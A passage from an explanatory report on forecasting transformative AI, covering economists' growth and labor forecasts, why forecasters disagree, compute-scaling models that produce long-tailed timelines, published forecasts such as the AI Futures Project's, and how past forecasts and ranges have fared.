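The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% if progress is rapid. In the rapid case, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI and most of the remaining decline to an aging population. The economists expected the richest tenth of households to hold 75% of wealth by 2050, or 80% if progress is rapid, up from 71.2% in 2023.

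These are large changes, but the United States has seen most of them before. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. No group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some research on advanced AI considers. In their written explanations, economists pointed to the decades electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to shortages of power, chips and data centers. Policymakers who ask an economist with this view for an AGI date will learn little about when to expect economic upheaval.

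Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. Another panel forecast higher growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers LEAP's survey of June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%. That panel includes many more people who work on AI, and the AI experts in the economists' study also expected more growth than the economists did.

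### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts. They combined slow and moderate progress into one case because participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress.

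| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster's doubt about the economy, given AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given AI progress | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| One forecaster's doubt about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the economy is far larger than disagreement about AI progress in both columns. Personal uncertainty is larger still, and for growth in 2030 it accounts for more than 80% of the variance, well above LEAP's 49%. This is probably because growth has a long, steady record that draws everyone's best guess toward the same number, while questions about AI adoption have little history to go on. The economists' results are closer to LEAP's where the past is a poorer guide. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement accounts for about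 40% of the variance, and for 62% among the AI experts.

The tiny share for AI progress needs careful reading, though, because it depends on how much the economists expect that progress to matter. The two parts of the variance that come from AI progress add up to:

p × (1 − p) × (gap in expected growth)²

Here p is the average probability of rapid progress, 14%, and the gap is the difference in average expected growth with and without rapid progress. The published figures imply a gap of about one percentage point, so the two parts together account for only 5.1% of the variance. Even if the economists disagreed as sharply as possible, with 14% of them certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain that it won't happen, disagreement about AI progress would account for only about 5% of the variance. If the gap were five percentage points and nothing else changed, AI progress would account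 for nearly 60%.

The method can also produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect about 2% growth otherwise. In this example, AI progress accounts for 89% of the variance, and the two forecasters disagree more about AI than about the economy. Cunningham's claim could therefore hold among people who expect AI to multiply growth, even though it fails among these economists.

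Two features of the study could make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. First, merging slow and moderate progress hides disagreement about which is more likely, and the economists differed widely on this, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. However, their median growth forecasts for the two cases were only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough estimate the merger hides less than 2% of the variance for 2030. Second, each description bundles many abilities, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different machines. Participants' explanations suggest that those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics. The researchers also had to discard up to about a fifth of the economists' forecasts on some questions because the fitted ranges contradicted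 one another.

A comparison with LEAP supports their conclusion. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study. Although the LEAP economists thought rapid progress was more likely, they did not expect more growth from it. They expected 3.0% growth by 2030 if it happened, slightly below the 3.3% expected by economists in the main study.

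### Whether arguments bring forecasters together

If forecasters disagree because they have seen different evidence, they should converge when they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the main part of the study of threats to humanity described earlier. From June to October, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast those threats, first alone and then in teams that mixed the two groups. They had financial incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. After months of debate their views had hardly converged, and the widest gap was over AI. At the end of the tournament, the two groups' median forecasts for extinction caused by AI differed eightfold.

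A tournament that covers many threats leaves limited time for each, so the institute ran a second study on AI alone, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group consisted of experts, and the skeptical group was mostly superforecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments at length and looked for the questions that divided them, but neither moved much toward the other. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

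The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. Both gave a roughly 90% chance that AI will exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Their forecasts of harm were also closer over a longer period. The skeptics' median probability that AI will cause severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, a broader category than existential catastrophe, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how quickly powerful AI would lead to disaster and how complete the disaster would be. The economists also disagreed more about what AI would do than about how capable it would become.

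Both studies concern the danger from AI, and people may defend an opinion about extinction more stubbornly than one about when transformative AI will arrive. Twenty-two people chosen for their opposing views are also a poor guide to how ordinary experts respond to argument. But the studies make it less likely that forecasters disagree mainly because they haven't heard the other side's case.

LEAP's results weaken some other explanations for the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and these were rarely statistically significant, so profession explains little of the spread. Forecasting skill doesn't explain much either, at least among the public, whose accuracy in earlier studies was only weakly related to how much AI progress they predicted. Haste isn't a full explanation, since economists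 who had spent about a day on a survey still disagreed.

The remaining disagreement is mostly over how to interpret the same evidence. One LEAP member described being torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and running out of training data, and thinking that people are deluded in believing intelligence is unique to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some members saw the boom in data centers as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without more staff. Both sides know about the data centers but disagree about which past event the boom most resembles, and no quick check can settle that.

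Disagreements can narrow as events unfold, even when argument has not narrowed them. The gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters on AI's expected impact fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 in nine months, with no organized debate, as both groups watched AI advance. One accepted proof would be enough to settle whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The panel had been split on this question, with a quarter of the experts giving it less than a 30% chance and another quarter giving it more than 81%.

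Disputes about the distant future offer fewer tests of this kind. The 22 participants in the follow-up study looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

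## Models and individual forecasters: why late dates stretch the curve

Some forecasters publish the reasoning behind their dates, often as a model. The usual approach estimates how much more computing power and algorithmic progress transformative AI would need, then compares that with how fast developers are adding both. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, set the pattern in 2020 with *Draft report on AI timelines*, often called the biological-anchors report. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or that evolution performed, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. These anchors differ by many factors of ten, so the forecast was very wide. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but a much simpler model of the same kind shows why most published forecasts rise early and trail off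 late.

### A model with an early peak and a long tail

Suppose transformative AI requires between 1 and 12 more factors of ten of combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, with every amount in that range equally likely. Ten times the computing power counts as one factor of ten, and so does an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power. Suppose also that developers add one factor of ten a year for four years, and then a quarter of a factor a year.

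If G is the number of factors of ten needed, the wait in years is:

t = G, if G is 4 or less

t = 4 + 4 × (G − 4), if G is more than 4

The 10th percentile of G is 2.1, which developers cover in 2.1 years. The median is 6.5, which takes 14 years because developers cover the first 4 factors in four years and need another ten years for the remaining 2.5. The 90th percentile is 10.9, which takes 31.6 years.

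The most likely years are the second, third and fourth, each with a 9.1% chance. Each later year, through year 36, has a 2.3% chance, because developers pass fewer of the possible requirements per year after the fourth. The chance of arrival within four years is only 27%, so most of the probability lies in later years that are individually unlikely.

Growth has to slow eventually, because a budget of $1 billion that grew tenfold every year would reach $10 trillion after four years. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord notes that some recent growth came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip production to AI, which cannot continue indefinitely. New factories take years to build. The supply of human writing is also limited, and each year's new books and papers add little to what already exists.

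### What the tail depends on

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 years | 14 years | 31.6 years |
| Growth never slows | 2.1 years | 6.5 years | 10.9 years |
| Growth slows to half a factor a year | 2.1 years | 9 years | 17.8 years |
| Up to 20 factors of ten needed | 2.9 years | 30 years | 60.4 years |

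The 10% date barely moves, because it depends on today's pace and the chance that little more growth is needed, but the 90% date changes by decades. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the next three years and have medians 16 years apart, only because one allows for a larger requirement.

Without the slowdown, the forecast is symmetrical and has no tail. But uncertainty about the pace can produce a tail even if growth never slows. Suppose the requirement is exactly six factors of ten. At one factor of ten a year, the wait is six years. Doubling the pace shortens the wait by three years, while halving it lengthens the wait by six.

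The model also leaves out obstacles that more computing cannot overcome. Ord thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, such AI may require conceptual breakthroughs. Wars and deliberate pauses would also mostly push dates later. Including these possibilities would lengthen the tail, and some of them could allow for the possibility that such AI never arrives.

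### AI that speeds up AI research

In the original model, AI does not speed up its own development. Suppose instead that after three factors of ten, AI does so much of the research that growth rises to three factors a year. The 10% date is still 2.1 years away, but the median falls from 14 years to 4.2 and the 90% date from 31.6 years to 5.6. If AI becomes this useful only after five factors of ten, which takes eight years, the median is 8.5 years and the 90% date is 10. The long tail disappears in both cases, and in the second the early peak moves to the ninth and tenth years.

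Nobody knows whether the effect will be this strong, and that uncertainty makes late dates more likely again. If a forecaster gives the three-factor version a 50% chance and the original model the other 50%, the median is 4.9 years and the 90% date is 27 years. The median is nine years earlier than in the original model, but the 90% date is only about four years earlier. A forecaster can therefore have a very early median and still think a wait of decades is possible.

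Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether such a feedback loop would speed up or die out. The answer depends on the returns to research, measured by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does the research, and the rate of research grows in proportion to software efficiency, then each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress explodes. With r = 0.5, each takes 41% longer, and progress keeps slowing. Even a strong loop could be held back, because finding better algorithms may require more computing power and every new system takes time to train.

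Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Because of this argument, Patel now expects it by 2030, since automated research would compress so much progress into a single year (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Ord considers an explosion credible but unlikely. AI can already write code and run simple experiments, but Ord doubts it can choose the right experiments or invent new designs, and thinks these tasks may be what limits progress.

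### The same shape in published forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, publishes a model and updates its authors' forecasts every few months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table compares these forecasts with the two described earlier from Ord's essay, which Forethought published in March 2026.

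| Forecaster and date | Threshold | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
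| Ord, March 2026 | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of progress | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |

In every row, the gap between the 50% and 90% dates is much longer than the gap between the 10% and 50% dates. The three August forecasts differ by five months at the 10% date, by about two years at the median and by forty years at the 90% date. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast peaks in 2028, two years before its median. Ord gives about a one in five chance of arrival within five years, but his probability averages less than half a percentage point a year between the 12th year and the 100th.

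The Automated Coder forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so their tails do not include deliberate slowdowns. Uncertainty about the pace of progress can still produce a late tail, as one of the project's simpler methods shows. The method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time half as long would make the date 11 months earlier, while one twice as long would make it 21 months later.

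By November the forecasters had moved their dates much earlier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This surprised the forecasters despite the long late tail in their forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

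Most of their new estimates put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the new speed-up, the median was February 2027. It moved later when the runs also had to match a lower speed-up in May. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These results depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3.

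Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz warns that past measurements are noisy and that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date.

### When a peak passes for a median

Lopsided forecasts are easy to misreport. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published.

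When the project released a new model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model's median settings. The project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and acknowledged that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The same mistake with the 14-year model above would make an unchanged forecast look as if it had moved back by ten years or more.

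### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Eight months earlier, Ord's essay gave Erdil's median for automating all remote work as 2045.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the 13-year gap between their forecasts makes it seem. When Patel asked about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, Erdil gave it about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

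A modest difference in probability can produce a large gap between medians because the cumulative curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%. In the 14-year model, the curve rises by only 2.3 percentage points a year after the fourth year. Suppose a second forecaster accepts that model but adds a separate 31% chance that a research feedback loop brings transformative AI within four years. The chance of arrival within four years then rises from 27% to 50%, and this 23-point increase moves the median from 14 years to 4.

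The milestones in the debate also differ. Superintelligence could exist in a data center well before machines have taken over all human work. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research is met when firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls arbitrary. A company could pass a much lower threshold as soon as its AI made any progress at all without people.

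But the two forecasters still disagree when we compare probabilities, since a 50% chance means odds four times as high as a 20% chance. They probably also differ more about the later years than about the period before 2029. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before, while in August Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would take until after April 2030. Comparing medians exaggerates their disagreement about the next two years, but comparing only their probabilities for 2029 would hide much of their disagreement about how likely a long wait is.

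Erdil traced most of the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI uses a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so well that it might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thought the evidence did not support a higher one. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

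Forecasters can also agree about progress on benchmarks and still give different dates. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect AI to keep improving on benchmarks but doubt that the scores are a good guide to progress toward human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded. Faster progress on benchmarks would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement.

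### Whether disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord concludes from disputes like this one that everyone should have a broad forecast. Ord's reasons are the argument about equally well-informed peers described earlier and the fact that experts from other fields bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed widely, but their curves overlapped a lot, and Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

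One reply is that forecasters with better models need not defer to people with worse ones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives this some support. It accepts that forecasters must rely partly on intuition, but argues that their intuition generally becomes more accurate as they learn more facts and weigh more arguments. Someone who has studied the question for years may therefore have few peers. Most of the researchers in ESPAI, for example, had not thought about it extensively.

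This reply justifies giving other people's forecasts less weight, but seldom no weight at all. Suppose that in August Kokotajlo had considered his own forecast four times as likely to be right as Lifland's. Averaging their probabilities with weights of 80% and 20% would have nearly doubled the chance of waiting beyond April 2030, from 10% to about 18%. The chance of arrival by November 2027 would have stayed above 42%, compared with 50% before.

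A forecaster who wants to give other forecasters almost no weight needs a track record showing that their own model is better. The AI Futures Project's record is mixed, since its model did not predict the speed-up in November. But deferring to people who expected slower progress would presumably have made that error worse. The episode is a good reason to widen the forecast toward earlier dates, but not to shift it later.

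Ord's conclusion also does not hold for everyone, because someone with an unusually broad forecast may narrow it by listening to others. Ord gives a 10% chance that the wait will exceed a century. Giving equal weight to someone who considers such a wait almost impossible would cut that to about 5%. For people with late medians, deferring to others mainly makes the forecast earlier. If Erdil gave Kokotajlo's opinion equal weight, Erdil's chance of an explosion before 2029 would rise from 20% to at least 35%.

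Agreement among forecasters deserves similar caution, because they often respond to the same news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks prominent forecasters' dates for the automation of most cognitive work. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, which the page links to rapid progress at Anthropic.

Deference also makes forecasts harder to combine. Surveys of Anthropic employees implied that the part of coding uplift above 1 was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In the simple uplift model, that choice moves the date from November 2027 to May 2028. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. Forecasters could prevent this by publishing two curves,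 one based on their own reading of the evidence and one adjusted for other people's views.

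## How past medians and ranges have fared

Predictions about AI have a reputation for naming dates that are too early, and it goes back to the field's founders. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to a forecast of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 1985. Two years later, Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

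Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI arriving.

Adding years to every new forecast, as a cautious reader of that record would do, would usually have increased the error in AI capability forecasts made since about 2021.

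### A mathematical milestone decades early

ESPAI's December 2024 median for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, roughly 29 years away. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Both results came less than two years after the forecast.

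LEAP's experts came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 of them in August and September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in 2037 or 2038. The solutions came before the 10% date, so they fell outside the 80% range that these medians imply.

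The middle half of the experts' answers for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%. A tenth of the experts gave 95% or more, and another tenth gave 10% or less. A range of probabilities can't contain the outcome, because the event either happens or doesn't. The range shows only that some experts were much less surprised than others.

Some of the low forecasts were partly about when a prize would be awarded. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many panelists who gave low probabilities thought this almost ruled out 2027 and 2030. Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics. They could cite the institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to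 solving one of them, within "a year or year and a half". The problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's solution came about two months after the year and a half had passed.

Other forecasts of the same achievement varied with the question. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from before 2030 to August 2045. That question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof probably wouldn't qualify because Alpöge guided the search, as described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* (2024) asked instead whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem to be solved. Its 225 forecasters said 40%, which looks far better than ESPAI's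 2054, but the question had no deadline, so someone could have answered 40% and still expected to wait thirty years.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Questions with a fixed date give a fairer test, because overestimates and underestimates can both become clear on the same day. The public survey of 421 people described earlier closed in January 2025 and asked about the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the answers with the results. The last column gives the share of respondents' own 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

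| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
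| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, three were too low and two were too high. This is a much better record than the one for the Millennium problems, although some of the accuracy was luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% on FrontierMath. AI Digest (2025) notes that by the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, that median was about 30 points too low, and the median of later answers was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was right because the two errors offset each other.

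Revenue was the clearest miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold in a year. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion.

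Respondents to the same survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangers. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, although the median forecast had been only 30%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described earlier for its failure to bring opponents together, also asked short-term questions. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

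| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that 2022 results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks fell in the far upper tail of forecasts made the year before. The ranges therefore failed along with the medians.

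The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat that rule.

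### Forecasts for 2026

In an October 2026 review, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated that progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The review also covered forecasts by Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

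METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human expert time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and judged in October that this was on track. If he is right, the 8-hour mark, which the median expert expected by 2030, is likely to come years early.

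Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for revenue across the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

### Dates that came too soon

Company leaders were the main group in Todd's review that overestimated progress, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which implies that leaders' predicted waits were too short by a factor of up to three. By comparison, ESPAI's median predicted wait for the mathematical milestone was too long by a factor of about 15.

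*AI 2027*, which used its authors' most likely dates rather than their medians, also predicted events somewhat too early. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation was lower. Todd cites a later estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months.

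Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. This matters because test scores could double without bringing the economic and social changes of transformative AI any closer.

Older records are mixed as well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had been about right overall on the milestones due by 2022. Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and economic measures. The more recent revenue forecasts were too low, so economic forecasts have no consistent bias that a reader could correct for.

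### How to score a range

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. A forecaster whose 80% ranges always contain the outcome is making them too wide. The last column of the table for 2025 gives the coverage on each question. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% target.

That figure is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes, and one surprise in revenue made 47 people miss at once. Coverage also doesn't show whether the misses were in the same direction. Todd counted three of five LEAP forecasts as inside the range, which would be ordinary coverage because LEAP's ranges usually hold the middle half of the probability. But the other two forecasts were both much too slow.

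Forecasters can also game coverage. Someone who gives an absurdly wide range on four questions and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth will score 80% without having said anything useful. A proper scoring rule prevents this. It is a penalty that forecasters minimize, on average, by reporting what they really believe. For an 80% range, one such rule is:

penalty = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the outcome falls outside it

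Raising the top of the range by $1 billion always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 10 if the outcome is above the new top. This lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%, so the best top is the forecaster's true 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best bottom is the 10th percentile.

Suppose one person had forecast 2025 revenue of $12 billion to $20 billion, and another $8 billion to $40 billion. Revenue was $30.4 billion, so the first forecast's penalty is 112 (8 for the width of its range plus 104 for missing the outcome), and the second's is 32, all for width. If revenue had been $16 billion, the penalties would have been 8 and 32, and the narrower range would have scored better.

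For a yes-or-no question, the usual rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. On the olympiad question, the penalty is 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 0.84 for the experts' 8.6%. It would have been 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

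A cumulative curve gives the probability that transformative AI will have arrived by each year, so a researcher can score it by adding up the Brier penalties for all the years. Scoring can begin before the event. For each year without transformative AI, the penalty is the square of the probability the forecaster gave to its having arrived, so people with late dates lead at first. Once it arrives, they receive a large penalty for every year in which their curve is still low. A good score today is therefore weak evidence that a late forecast is right.

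### When everyone makes the same mistake

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between people, but it leaves errors that they share. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared part, with variance τ², and a personal part, with variance σ², and that the parts are independent. For n forecasters:

variance of the average's error = τ² + σ²/n

The differences between forecasters can be used to estimate σ², the variance of their individual errors, but not τ², the variance of the error they share. If both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 10 years, an analyst who relies on the spread among 277 experts, the number in the LEAP survey, would put the standard error of their average at 0.6 years. The true figure is just over 10 years, so the whole panel is about as accurate as two independent forecasters would be. The median has the same weakness because a shared error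 moves every answer, including the middle one.

Agreement between groups did not protect the METR or Millennium problem forecasts from error. In the METR forecasts, the medians of three very different groups lay within half an hour of one another, and AI had reached the lowest of them before the survey closed. If Todd's 6 hours proves right, all three medians will have missed by at least 2.5 hours, five times the gap between the highest and lowest. On the Millennium problems, experts of every profession, superforecasters and the public also gave similar median probabilities.

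Forecasters can make the same errors for ordinary reasons. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread what steady progress means for a low score. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay near zero for years and then climb quickly. Anyone looking at the same charts could make both mistakes. The questionnaire can also introduce an error, as the outdated revenue figure did.

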